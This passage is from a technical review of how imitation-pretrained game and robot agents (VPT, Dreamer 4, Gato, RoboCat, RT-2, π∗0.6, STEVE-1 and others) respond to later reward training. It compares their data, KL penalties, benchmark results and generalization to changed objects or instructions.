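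Web searches found about 270,000 hours of video. Filtering out other game modes and footage with logos or webcam pictures left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labeled these with actions, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned to imitate those actions in 30 passes over the data, which took nine days on 720 GPUs. Far less contractor data might have been enough. In a smaller experiment, the cloned policies stopped getting better at crafting once the labeling model had trained on about 100 hours of contractor recordings, which cost roughly $2,000.

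The clone doesn't copy human play perfectly. Players press nothing in 35 percent of frames, but early clones often pressed nothing in more than 95 percent, so the researchers deleted the idle frames from the data. This fixed the problem but left the final clone with almost no examples of a player waiting.

### What the clone could do, and what it had learned but didn't show

Left to play for an hour in a new world, the clone (which Baker and colleagues call the foundation model) made 0.19 crafting tables on average, compared with 5.44 for contractors. The clone also chopped trees, swam, hunted animals, took items from village chests, and climbed by jumping and placing blocks under itself.

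The model had learned more than its play before fine-tuning showed. That play stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining, but later snapshots kept giving better results after fine-tuning. Similarly, a version with 71 million parameters played better than the half-billion version before fine-tuning, but worse after it. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger models had fitted the visual peculiarities of web video too closely and adjusted quickly once they were trained on footage from the game engine used in the tests. GPT-3 could also do much more than it did when users simply asked.

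Baker and colleagues tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. The first used about 3,000 hours of clips from the opening minutes of videos whose descriptions suggested a new game. These clips were already part of the pretraining data. The fine-tuned model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks, but showed no new behaviors.

For the second dataset, contractors recorded 420 hours of ten-minute sessions in which they built a basic house. Fine-tuning on these recordings increased the number of crafting tables the model made by a factor of 213, and the model began to make wooden tools and then stone ones. Many of the contractors had begun by making those tools, so the model was learning what the recordings showed, but it still needed the pretraining to do so. When the researchers varied the amount of pretraining data, the model made stone tools after house fine-tuning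 only if it had been pretrained on the full 70,000 hours.

The factor of 213 is hard to reconcile with the clone's rate of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, since together they imply about 40 tables an hour, seven times what contractors made. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that the same clone made a crafting table in only 1.7 percent of hour-long episodes. If the clone's true rate were near 0.02 tables an hour, the fine-tuned model would make about four, which is more plausible, but this explanation of the discrepancy is a guess.

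House fine-tuning took 16 GPUs about six hours, well under 1 percent of the pretraining effort even allowing for newer hardware. Post-training of language models is similarly small relative to pretraining. Fine-tuning may also have changed behavior other than building, because Baker and colleagues saw the fine-tuned model raid villages and hunt animals more often. However, they give no counts, and the contractors may have done the same while gathering materials. Checking the contractors' recordings for raids would help distinguish copying from a broader change in behavior.

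### Reward for every step toward a diamond pickaxe

In reward training, the goal was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of starting in a new world. More than half the time, proficient players need over twenty minutes. An agent rewarded only for the pickaxe would almost never have received a reward, so Baker and colleagues rewarded each item on the way. Each kind of wooden or stone item was worth 1 point, coal and torches 2 each, each kind of iron item 4, and a diamond pickaxe 8. They divided the points for bulk items, so that each of the first 20 planks earned 1/20 and each of the first three pieces of iron ore earned 4/3. Diamonds earned 8/3 each, without limit. Collecting the full quota of every item below diamond earned 24 points.

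The second stage used a clone with 248 million parameters to save computation. The clone played about 1.3 million episodes, or around 200,000 hours. This was nearly three times the length of the web video, although the clone had trained on that video many times. Measured by hours of experience, this stage was much larger than InstructGPT's second stage.

| Starting policy | KL penalty | Average reward | Furthest item |
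|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | No | Near 0 | Occasional sticks |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe |
| Early-game model | No | Stalled after about 100,000 episodes | Crafting table |

The agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably, though it sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves. The foundation model learned everything up to iron ore and furnaces but did not learn to smelt iron ingots. Baker and colleagues say this was probably because it so rarely smelted one, even when it had the materials. The reweighting formula does not account for this exploration problem.

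The early-game model, fine-tuned on opening minutes of play, got much further. It made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20 percent and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent. The corresponding rates for people given the same goal were 57, 15 and 12 percent. The agent was at least as good as people at getting iron pickaxes and diamonds. But people who found a diamond usually went on to make the pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, while the agent did so about one time in eight.

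In a preliminary comparison, the early-game model was a better starting point for reward training than the house-building model, even though the house-building model played better beforehand and could already make stone tools. The house-building model learned faster at first, but the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes and began to show signs of smelting iron. This may be because house builders had no use for iron.

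The designers rewarded the agent for collecting coal and extra logs because both can fuel a furnace. The agent rarely burned coal or collected the extra logs, but it unexpectedly learned to burn its old wooden pickaxes once it had moved on to iron tools.

An agent can learn to find diamonds without human recordings, despite the failure from random weights. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes Dreamer 3, which learned to collect them from scratch. Every Dreamer 3 agent trained on Minecraft succeeded, and Hafner and colleagues put Dreamer 3's practice at 1,400 hours. However, it had an easier interface than VPT. It received a list of its inventory and could craft an item with a single abstract action, while VPT had to drag materials around a window with the mouse. The comparison suggests that the clone mattered so much in VPT partly because VPT's controls, and perhaps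 its learning algorithm, made exploration hard.

### The run without a KL penalty

The KL penalty in VPT differs from the one in the reweighting formula. Baker and colleagues used

$$L=\rho\sum_a \pi_0(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the frozen policy from before reward training and $\pi$ is the one in training. The average is over the actions the old policy would take, and the formula's penalty averages over the new policy's actions. Suppose the old policy chose between two actions equally often and the new one almost never takes the second. As the probability of the second action approaches zero, the formula's penalty levels off at 0.69, while Baker and colleagues' penalty grows without limit. At a probability of one in a hundred it is already 1.6, and at one in ten thousand it is 3.9. Their version is therefore particularly suited to keeping rarely useful actions available.

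They also reduced the penalty's weight during training. It started at 0.2 and was multiplied by 0.9995 after each of about 4,000 rounds, which would leave it near 0.03. This was meant to protect the old skills early on, but let the agent depart from human play later if that earned more reward.

Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes. The agent reliably obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, the four items the early-game model could already get without reward training. Baker and colleagues think that as the agent got better at chopping and making planks, it lost the latent ability to make a wooden pickaxe before that ability had earned a reward.

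That explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the stalled progress and did not measure forgetting directly. They could have tested both agents at intervals during training by placing them at a crafting table with the right materials and counting the pickaxes they made. A steady decline in the unpenalized agent's count would have left little doubt that it was forgetting.

The two runs also differed in learning rate. At the normal rate, the unpenalized agent never learned to collect logs, so the researchers lowered the rate to less than a sixth of that, the best of five settings they tried. Slower learning could explain part of the stall. The penalty was also the agent's main encouragement to explore, since it replaced the bonus for varied actions that reinforcement learning often uses. Without either, the agent may have stopped exploring even if it hadn't forgotten its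 skills. Each result also comes from a single training run. The experiment gives good reason to keep a penalty when training a clone on reward, but it doesn't establish why the penalty helps.

VPT shows that starting from a clone can make a very hard sequence of rewards learnable. It can't show how broadly reward training changed the agent, because that training covered a single sequence of items in one game, and all the results reported afterwards are for that sequence. The foundation model could swim and hunt, but nobody reported whether the agent still could after 200,000 hours of pursuing diamonds, or whether it behaved differently in a village.

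The closest the paper comes to directing the clone toward other goals is an experiment with text, before any reward training. About 17,000 hours of the videos had captions, and the researchers fine-tuned the clone to take them as an extra input. A caption such as "I'm going to collect seeds" then made it collect more seeds, and one about exploring made it travel farther. Captions about hunting or picking flowers had no such success. When the agent had the materials for a stone pickaxe and the caption asked for a wooden one, it often made the stone one anyway. Text could shift the agent between things players commonly do early in the game, but not reliably override what they would do next. (STEVE-1, a later Minecraft agent, took instruction-following much further.)

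### Dreamer 4: practice inside a learned copy of the game

Dreamer 4, a 2025 agent from Google DeepMind, also learns by cloning and then by reward, but it never plays the real game during training. Hafner and colleagues used 2,541 hours of the VPT contractors' recordings. They first trained a two-billion-parameter network to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions. They then trained it to imitate the players' actions and predict rewards for 20 labeled tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace. Finally, they trained the policy on gameplay the network generated. After each action, the network generated the next frames and predicted the reward, and training made actions more or less likely depending on whether the outcome was better than expected.

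In this last stage, a KL penalty kept the policy near a frozen copy of the clone. The penalty averages over the new policy's actions, as in the reweighting formula. Hafner and colleagues chose this form to confine the agent to reasonable behavior. They also froze nearly the whole network and trained only small output sections on top of it, so reward training could erase relatively little.

In testing, each agent played 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the agent obtained each item.

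| Item | Clone from random weights | Clone from Gemma 3 | Clone from the world model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ingot | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | 0.7 |

Reward training helped most with the hardest items. It also cut the agent's average time to an iron pickaxe from 17 minutes to about 13. Success on the easiest items fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. All of these items were trained tasks, so the table doesn't show what happened to the clone's other abilities.

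Gemma 3 is a vision-language model that Google pretrained on far more data than the other starting points. Starting from Gemma 3 produced a much better clone than starting from random weights, but a world model trained to predict Minecraft video was a better starting point still. Language pretraining therefore helped the agent play Minecraft, but video pretraining could replace it. The comparison somewhat favors the world model, because it was trained on the same game in which the agent was tested.

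The task labels mattered even more. During the tests, the agent received a fixed sequence of task prompts, from collecting ten logs to mining diamonds. The clone built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1 percent of episodes without task labels and 16.9 percent with them, a larger gain than reward training produced. The people who wrote the prompts supplied the order of the steps, whereas VPT had to learn it.

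Dreamer 4 used about 28 times less data than VPT's clone, which trained on the 70,000 hours of video that survived filtering. Hafner and colleagues put the ratio at 100 because they count all 270,000 hours that Baker and colleagues found. The quantity of video still seems to have mattered less than VPT suggested. A plain clone trained from scratch on relevant parts of the contractor recordings, with no task labels, made crafting tables in 63.8 percent of episodes, compared with 4.7 percent for VPT's early-game model. The newer clone also had sharper images and a different architecture, so data selection may explain only part of the gap.

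None of the ablations removes the cloned start or the KL penalty, so although the paper shows how much reward training improved the clone, it doesn't show how much that training depended on starting from one. Training a policy with random initial output weights inside the same world model would have tested this. That policy would probably have struggled with crafting by mouse, as VPT's randomly initialized policy did, but nobody has reported the experiment.

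Practicing in a learned model also led to worse performance. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 percent of hour-long episodes, while VPT's reward-trained agent, which had practiced an enormous amount in the real game, found them in almost 20 percent of ten-minute episodes.

The paper tests the world model out of distribution, but not the agent. The researchers trained a version on video from all over Minecraft but gave it the players' actions only for the ordinary landscape. They checked its predictions in two other regions, the Nether, an underworld of lava, and the End, a place of yellow blocks and black towers. On two measures of image similarity, it achieved 76 and 80 percent of the improvement achieved by a model trained with all the actions. So a network can learn what the controls do in one place and apply this elsewhere, provided it has seen video of the other place. A policy would need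 more than this to play well there, because it also has to choose what to do.

### Thirty training tasks and eight hundred tests

*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (He, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) comes closer to testing how far the effects of reward training spread. It introduces a Minecraft agent called CrossHA (CrossAgent in parts of the paper) that can act at several levels, by pressing individual keys, issuing broader movement commands, or naming an object and its position on the screen. To kill a sheep, for example, it tends to search with movement commands and then use the more precise kinds of action to aim and strike.

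The agent began as Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters. It first imitated recordings that mixed the different kinds of command. The first round of reward training was still a form of imitation, because the agent got a point whenever its command translated into the action the demonstrator had taken. In the second round, it played the game and got a point for completing a task, minus a small penalty for long outputs. This round used only 30 tasks, ten each of mining, killing and crafting.

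He and colleagues then tested the agent on a suite of more than 800 tasks. It succeeded 68.8 percent of the time on tasks used in reward training and 49.1 percent on others. Its success rate fell only from 83.7 to 78.8 percent for crafting, but from 70.7 to 40.0 percent for mining and from 52.1 to 28.4 percent for killing. Crafting probably fell less because most recipes share the same steps of opening the recipe book, filtering it, clicking an icon and collecting the item. Mining an unfamiliar material may require the agent to find it first.

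These figures don't show how much of the success on untrained tasks came from reward training, because the agent could already do some of those tasks beforehand. The paper offers a comparison for a simpler agent that could only name objects and positions. With supervised training alone, it succeeded on 6.7 percent of crafting tasks and 37.1 percent of mining tasks. A reward-trained version succeeded on 57.2 percent of crafting tasks and 27.2 percent of mining tasks outside its reward training. The comparison is rough because the two versions also had different supervised data, and their test tasks weren't identical. ROCKET-3, another Minecraft agent, allows a closer comparison between reward training and further imitation.

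He and colleagues also report that CrossHA had a higher average success rate than OpenHA, an earlier agent from the same group, at 54.6 against 31.5 percent. But it completed a smaller share of tasks at least once, at 58.7 against 62.8 percent. This would make sense if reward training mostly made the agent more reliable at what it could already do, but the comparison is weak evidence either way because the reported numbers are inconsistent. For crafting, CrossHA's average success rate is 78.8 percent, but the share of tasks it ever completed is 72.7 percent. Over a single set of tasks, the average can't be higher than that share.

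The paper's ablations restrict the kinds of command or omit the first round of reward training, which lowers average success from 54.6 to 41.6 percent. Every version keeps the initial imitation stage and is built on a vision-language model. As with Dreamer 4, nobody has measured how much the imitation stage contributes, and here nobody could separate its contribution from that of language.

The tests also measure only whether the agent completed its assigned task. Ten of the thirty training tasks rewarded killing, but He and colleagues don't report whether the agent attacked more animals after training when told to mine or craft.

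## Gato and robot models trained mainly on demonstrations

The Minecraft agents learned from many players, but in only one game. Gato, which DeepMind presented in May 2022, used a single network to learn hundreds of tasks by imitation, including games and the control of simulated robots. Several robot models have since built on the same idea. These systems offer a test of whether varied pretraining makes later training generalize more broadly, but an imperfect one, because Gato learned very little of its behavior from people and most of the newer robot models start from language models.

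### One kind of sequence for 604 tasks

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato to play Atari games, caption images, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm. They kept it to 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control the arm in real time. Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers work on sequences of tokens, so the researchers had to turn everything an agent sees and does into tokens.

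Gato splits text into word pieces numbered from 0 to 31,999 and images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Button presses are already whole numbers. Continuous values, such as the torque at a robot's joint, are sorted into 1,024 equal bins, whose tokens are numbered from 32,000 upward. Actions lie between −1 and 1, so a torque of 0.5 falls into bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. Each moment of an episode then consists of observation tokens, a separator, and the tokens for the demonstrator's action.

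Gato learns by predicting the next token, with a loss of

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l\,\log p_\theta(s_l\mid s_1,\dots,s_{l-1})$$

where $s_l$ is the token at position $l$. The mask $m_l$ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so Gato never has to predict what it will see. On a page of text this is the ordinary language-model objective, and on a recording of play it is behavioral cloning.

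Since many tasks look alike, Gato also needs a prompt that identifies the current one. In a quarter of the training sequences, the researchers used part of another episode by the same agent on the same task as the prompt. In tests, they used a successful demonstration. However, Gato can process only 1,024 tokens at a time, which may cover just a few moments of play when the observations include images. That is enough to identify a task but provides little evidence about the demonstrator's habits.

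Gato scored at least halfway between random play and the expert on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a network of the same size trained only on Atari did so on 44.

### Whose behavior Gato copied

Nearly all of Gato's control data came from other artificial agents. The paper lists 596 control tasks (the eight text and image datasets apparently bring the total to 604). For 543 of them, Reed and colleagues recorded reinforcement learning agents during training. These recordings supplied about 83 percent of the control data in each training batch. A scripted program with access to hidden information solved another 46 tasks, in which an agent follows instructions in a grid of squares. The block-stacking recordings came from an earlier robot agent.

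Human play contributed indirectly to four tasks with a simulated arm, where the recorded agent had learned from human demonstrations. The paper doesn't give the source of one remaining dataset, Playroom. People wrote most of the text and captions, but text and images made up only 14.7 percent of training.

This makes "human imitation prior" the wrong description of Gato. The mixture hypothesis requires demonstrators whose traits carry over from one situation to another, and most of Gato's demonstrators were specialists. The agent that played Pong never appears in a warehouse puzzle, so the data can't link its behavior in the two settings. The best case for consistent traits is one agent that played 255 levels of a 3D environment. The training data also included only episodes that earned at least 80 percent of the expert's return, which removed most of the clumsy play. If fine-tuning failed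 to change Gato's behavior broadly, that would be weak evidence about agents that had copied many people.

Training one network on both text and control doesn't ensure that it connects them. When Reed and colleagues mapped Gato's internal activations for 11 tasks in two dimensions, data that paired images with text largely overlapped with plain text, but tasks involving actions formed separate clusters. Such a map is weak evidence, though it fits some of the fine-tuning results. Reed and colleagues also warned that behavior such as fighting in an arcade game might carry over to the wrong context, but they didn't test for this.

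### Four tasks that Gato had not seen

To test how pretraining affects how well a model learns new tasks, Reed and colleagues held out four tasks and fine-tuned smaller models, with 364 million parameters, on up to 1,000 episodes of each. They compared a model pretrained on all the data, one pretrained only on control data from the same domain, one pretrained only on text and images, and one with random initial weights.

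| Held-out task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembly with a simulated arm | Best, by a small margin | Second best | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in the right order | No better than same domain | Close to the maximum score | Helpful |
| Atari Boxing | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

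Most of the benefit came from closely related tasks. Text and images helped only on the apple task, perhaps because its environment looks fairly natural. In Boxing, the model trained from random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones, even though the full pretraining data included dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data.

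All of these results required fine-tuning. In early trials, prompting Gato with demonstrations in a new environment did not significantly improve its performance.

Pretraining helped much more with the real robot arm. Every stacking episode in the pretraining data put a red block on a blue one. The researchers then collected 500 human demonstrations of putting the blue block on a green one, which took under three hours, and mixed in some simulated examples. The fine-tuned Gato succeeded 60 percent of the time. A behavior cloning model trained from random weights succeeded once in 200 attempts. That model consistently moved toward the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but almost never made a stable stack. So Gato's advantage was probably its skill at handling the blocks, which it had learned from the red-on-blue episodes.

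Even here, the variety of Gato's data may not explain the benefit. In simulated stacking, a model pretrained on stacking alone did best overall. Gato's experiments support pretraining on related control tasks much more strongly than pretraining on everything at once.

### RoboCat's new tasks and its practice loop

A year later, *RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) trained a similar network on data focused on robot arms. Reinforcement-learning agents supplied most of the simulated episodes, and people operating the arms remotely supplied most of the physical ones. RoboCat receives its task as a picture of the finished result, such as an apple in a bowl. It trained on 240 task variations, and the researchers then fine-tuned it separately on each of 13 others.

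The table gives success rates in percent for some of those new tasks, by the number of human demonstrations used in fine-tuning.

| New task | 500 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Putting fruit into a bowl | 84 | 84 |
| Taking fruit out of a bowl | 64 | 72 |
| Fitting wooden shapes into matching holes | 6 | 13 |
| Taking the shapes out again | 70 | 82 |
| Lifting a gear with an unfamiliar three-fingered hand | 56 | 86 |

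For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned image-recognition networks on 1,000 demonstrations of each task, and these performed very poorly. This shows that pretraining on robot data helps more than pretraining on images. It can't show whether the robot pretraining had to be imitation, because the image-recognition networks had never controlled anything before fine-tuning.

A more limited version of RoboCat, pretrained only on recordings of artificial agents, never succeeded at the real blue-on-green task without fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 episodes from another artificial agent, it succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent after 100 human demonstrations. With 500 episodes, the rates were 84 and 88 percent. An agent pretrained without human demonstrations can evidently still learn well from them afterwards, at least in block stacking.

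The full RoboCat also outperformed the limited version on the tasks the limited version was trained on. Variety seems to help when the tasks share skills. RoboCat's additional data was all robot manipulation, while Gato's included Atari and web pages, which may explain why Gato's stacking result looks like the opposite.

Bousmalis and colleagues call RoboCat self-improving because it generates some of its own training data, but the process doesn't use reinforcement learning. People first demonstrate a new task 100 to 1,000 times, and the researchers fine-tune a copy of RoboCat on the demonstrations. They then record the copy practicing the task on real robots and train a new generalist on all the old and new data. In a small test, a model trained with the practice episodes outperformed one trained with the demonstrations alone on all four tasks.

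The training in this loop is still cloning. A learned classifier predicts whether each attempt succeeded, but the researchers use its output to match episodes with goal pictures and to decide when to reset the scene. Nothing in the training makes a successful action more probable than a failed one under the same goal. If the robot drops an apple beside the bowl, that episode can stay in the data as a correct demonstration of how to put an apple beside a bowl. Bousmalis and colleagues acknowledge that the loop partially implements reinforcement learning, since people choose what to practice and successful copies produce useful data. But RoboCat is never trained on reward, so it can't show what reward training erases from a clone.

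### Robot actions as words

Gato was a new network that gave text and robot actions separate token numbers. RT-2, the later Google DeepMind model, wrote actions in the vocabulary of an existing vision-language model. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes each action with eight numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, one for how far the gripper should open, and one for whether the task is finished.

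The model divides the range of each continuous number into 256 bins. If the gripper could move up to 5 centimeters left or right per step, each bin would cover about 0.4 millimeters, and a move of 1 centimeter to the right would be bin 153. One of the two models that Brohan and colleagues started from already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it could output "153". For the other, they reassigned the 256 least-used tokens to the bins. The robot's instruction is phrased as a question about what action to take, and the model answers with a string of numbers.

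*OpenVLA* (2024) describes the same approach with Llama 2, whose vocabulary had only 100 spare places, so OpenVLA's developers also overwrote the 256 least-used tokens. OpenVLA sets its bins between the 1st and 99th percentile of each movement in the training data, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), which uses the model to compare reward training with further imitation. Without that limit, a few extreme movements in the recordings would widen the bins, and ordinary movements would be encoded less precisely. Later models often compress actions further. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes the FAST+ scheme, which transforms the numbers to remove redundancy and then merges common sequences, so that a few tokens can encode an action.

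Brohan and colleagues kept mixing the original web data into RT-2's training on robot data, and found that the resulting policies generalized better than policies trained on robot data alone. Ouyang and colleagues similarly mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning. OpenVLA's training, by contrast, scores only the action tokens, so it does not directly preserve the model's ability to answer questions about images. Researchers disagree about how much visual knowledge robot models lose this way.

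The benefit of web knowledge is clearest in tests that relied on cues missing from RT-2's robot data, which came from 13 robots in an office kitchen. RT-2 could place an object next to a particular number or icon, and could pick the smallest or largest object or the one closest to another, although no demonstration had involved these cues or relations. When it wrote out a short plan first, it chose a rock as an improvised hammer and an energy drink for someone tired.

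RT-2 learned from the robot data how to pick things up and put them down, and from the web data which things to choose. Brohan and colleagues say that its physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data. InstructGPT similarly knew French before anyone trained it to be helpful, but RT-2's knowledge and motor skills also come from different datasets.

These results favor the hypothesis that breadth depends on language, but only for skill. In each case the instruction named or implied what the person wanted, and RT-2 worked out which object fit. To test conduct, researchers would leave the preference unstated. For example, they could fine-tune the robot to carry glasses gently and then see whether it carries eggs gently without being told.

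### Practice with reward in homes and games

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, has developed a series of VLAs that move away from representing actions as ordinary tokens. Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe π0.5 as having two levels. The upper level produces compressed action tokens, and the lower level turns this plan into continuous movement by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them step by step into a smooth motion. Its successor, π0.6, has a larger network, and π∗0.6 adds reward to the training.

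*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduced the reward method, RECAP. Robots attempt a task, people mark whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert can take over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. If an action leaves the robot closer to finishing than expected, the action's advantage is positive. The policy then trains by imitation on all the data, including the failures, with an extra input that marks each action as good or bad according to its advantage. When the robot is deployed, the engineers set that input to "good".

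This has nearly the same effect as the reweighting formula for a clone with a KL penalty. For a situation $o$ and an instruction $\ell$, the improved policy is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid o,\ell)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o,\ell)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid \text{good},o,\ell)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid o,\ell)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the behavior in the data. Here a larger $\beta$ means a stronger push toward good actions, whereas in the earlier formula it meant a stronger pull toward the clone. Suppose the data shows robots lifting a cup by its handle 30 percent of the time and by its rim 70 percent, and the value function marks 80 percent of the handle lifts as good but only 20 percent of the rim lifts. At $\beta=1$ the policy uses the handle 63 percent of the time, and at $\beta=2$ about 87 percent. A grip that never occurs in the data stays at zero, which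 is one reason expert corrections are useful.

The extra input also resembles a hand-labeled version of the variable in the mixture hypothesis. The network learns how good and bad attempts differ, and the engineers choose which kind it imitates. But the label records only progress on the task. A robot that knocked over a lamp while quickly folding shirts would still get the "good" label unless the accident slowed it down or someone counted the attempt as a failure.

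π∗0.6 began with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. Amin and colleagues then specialized it to each task with further demonstrations and practice. They report that practice more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. The laundry is a real test of skill in new conditions.

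These figures come from the company itself, and its method makes it hard to isolate the effect of reward on a model trained only by imitation. The developers label actions as good or bad during the large pretraining stage too, so π∗0.6 has learned from more than imitation even before it practices. It is also specialized for one task at a time, whereas a single round of post-training for InstructGPT covered thousands of different requests.

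*SIMA 2* (2025) introduces DeepMind's most comparable game agent, which uses the language model Gemini even more extensively. The agent acts in a variety of 3D virtual worlds, talks with the user, and follows instructions given in words and pictures. It teaches itself in a new world by having Gemini invent tasks and reward its attempts. DeepMind calls it a step change from SIMA 1, which handled only simple commands. SIMA 2's breadth can't be attributed to imitation of play, because Gemini is the base of the agent as well as the source of its tasks and rewards.

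### When objects move or the instruction changes

Independent tests of VLAs have been less encouraging than their developers' demonstrations. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A variant called LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction (but not its meaning), or the task itself, one at a time.

In *CounterAlign*, Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the original LIBERO demonstrations and ran them on the altered versions. These are the success rates in percent, averaged here over LIBERO's four groups of tasks.

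| Model | New appearance | New positions | Reworded instruction | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 47 | 6 | 59 | 1 |
| VLA-Adapter | 74 | 0 | 91 | 20 |
| xVLA | 79 | 6 | 83 | 17 |
| π0.5 | 86 | 27 | 95 | 25 |
| CounterAlign | 81 | 41 | 97 | 41 |

The rewording test doesn't change the scene, so it roughly shows how π0.5 performs under familiar conditions. When the objects are moved, its score falls from 95 percent to 27 percent, and VLA-Adapter's falls from 91 percent to zero. Robots that had learned to locate objects by sight should do much better than this. Many of these policies have probably learned a path that happened to end at the object, as the CoinRun agent learned to run to the place where the coin had always been.

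The high scores for reworded instructions are hard to interpret because a robot could succeed either by understanding the new wording or by ignoring it and repeating the movements it had learned for that scene. Kondoh and colleagues make this point about their own results, and the last column supports it. When told to do something else, π0.5 succeeds a quarter of the time and OpenVLA-OFT almost never does.

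These success rates can't show whether a robot failed because it was unable to do the new task or because it competently did the old one, which would be goal misgeneralization. Counting how often it completed the old task would help distinguish the two. The difference matters for how robots behave because people often use words to tell them what not to do, and an instruction to leave a knife where it is has no effect on a robot that has learned to ignore words.

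This is consistent with RT-2's results with icons and rocks. RT-2 learned from 130,000 episodes of about 700 tasks in similar kitchen scenes, where the image alone was often not enough to determine what to do. If a dataset shows only one task in each scene, cloning doesn't train the policy to use the instruction. A language model inside the robot therefore helps only to the extent that the demonstrations make its knowledge useful for predicting actions.

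Kondoh and colleagues tried to make a robot policy's actions depend on the instruction, using only existing recordings. They paired successful actions with the wrong instructions, so that reaching for a bowl became an example of what not to do when asked for a bottle. They then trained networks to tell right pairings from wrong ones, and expert actions from the policy's own, and used these networks to compute a reward. Starting from π0.5, they trained the policy on this reward.

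Average success rose from 27 to 41 percent with new positions and from 25 to 41 percent with different tasks. For positions, most of the gain came from the reward, since a version without any mismatched instructions already reached 38 percent. For different tasks, that version reached only 31 percent, so most of the gain came from the mismatched pairs. Success with new-looking objects fell by about five points. On a physical robot, average success across four tasks rose from 48 to 63 percent, though each task had only ten trials, most of them with the objects slightly displaced.

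These tests aren't fully independent, because Kondoh and colleagues developed one of the methods they compare. They also cite three other benchmarks, LIBERO-Plus, LIBERO-Para and LIBERO-X, as evidence that VLAs are brittle when scenes or wording change. Their own table supports this strongly for changes in position but only partly for changes in wording, where only OpenVLA-OFT clearly does poorly.

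## Applying the language-model training recipe to game agents

A robot that contains a language model won't necessarily respond to words. Several research groups have instead started with agents that learned by copying people, and given them a second stage of training like the one that turned GPT-3 into an assistant. Redirecting an agent this way can take very little computing or data. One group spent about $60 on computing, and another needed only about a hundred comparisons between runs to teach a network which route its agent should take. The experiments seldom tested whether a new preference carries over to situations outside its training.

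### STEVE-1: written instructions for VPT

*STEVE-1* (Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues, 2023) describes fine-tuning VPT to follow short written instructions. The agent, also called STEVE-1, combines a policy that tries to reach a given scene with a small network that turns words into scenes. Both rely on MineCLIP, an existing model trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts to represent text and clips as the same kind of numerical code. A clip of someone digging gets a code close to the one for "dig a hole".

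To train the policy, the researchers picked random moments in recorded play and labeled up to ten seconds of the actions before each one with MineCLIP's code for the clip at that moment. If a player had just broken a log, the recording became a demonstration of how to reach a scene with a broken log. This method, called hindsight relabeling, needs no human labels because every recording shows how to reach the situation the player ended up in. The team fine-tuned a 248-million-parameter version of VPT on 54 million frames, about a month of play, most of it from OpenAI's contractors and the rest from VPT agents.

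The second network translates the code for a piece of text into the code for a clip. Only this network used the 2,000 short human-labeled segments, which add up to less than half an hour of play. The researchers added 8,000 instructions from a language model and used MineCLIP to find matching clips. So the agent learned what words refer to from the labels, while its ability to pursue a goal came from VPT and the unlabeled play. The $60 paid for twelve hours on eight rented GPUs, and the fine-tuning took about 1 percent as much computation as the pretraining.

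After this training, the policy still often ignored its goal and did what VPT would have done anyway. Lifshitz and colleagues therefore amplified the goal's influence while the agent played. Their rule has the same form as the one π∗0.6 uses to favor good actions, with the goal in place of the "good" label and an exponent of $1+\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, so a larger $\lambda$ amplifies the goal more. For example, if the goal raises the probability of digging from 10 to 20 percent, setting $\lambda=6$ raises it to 97 percent. The best values of $\lambda$ were between 5 and 7, and with amplification the agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as without it. Fine-tuning alone therefore redirected VPT much less than STEVE-1's results suggest.

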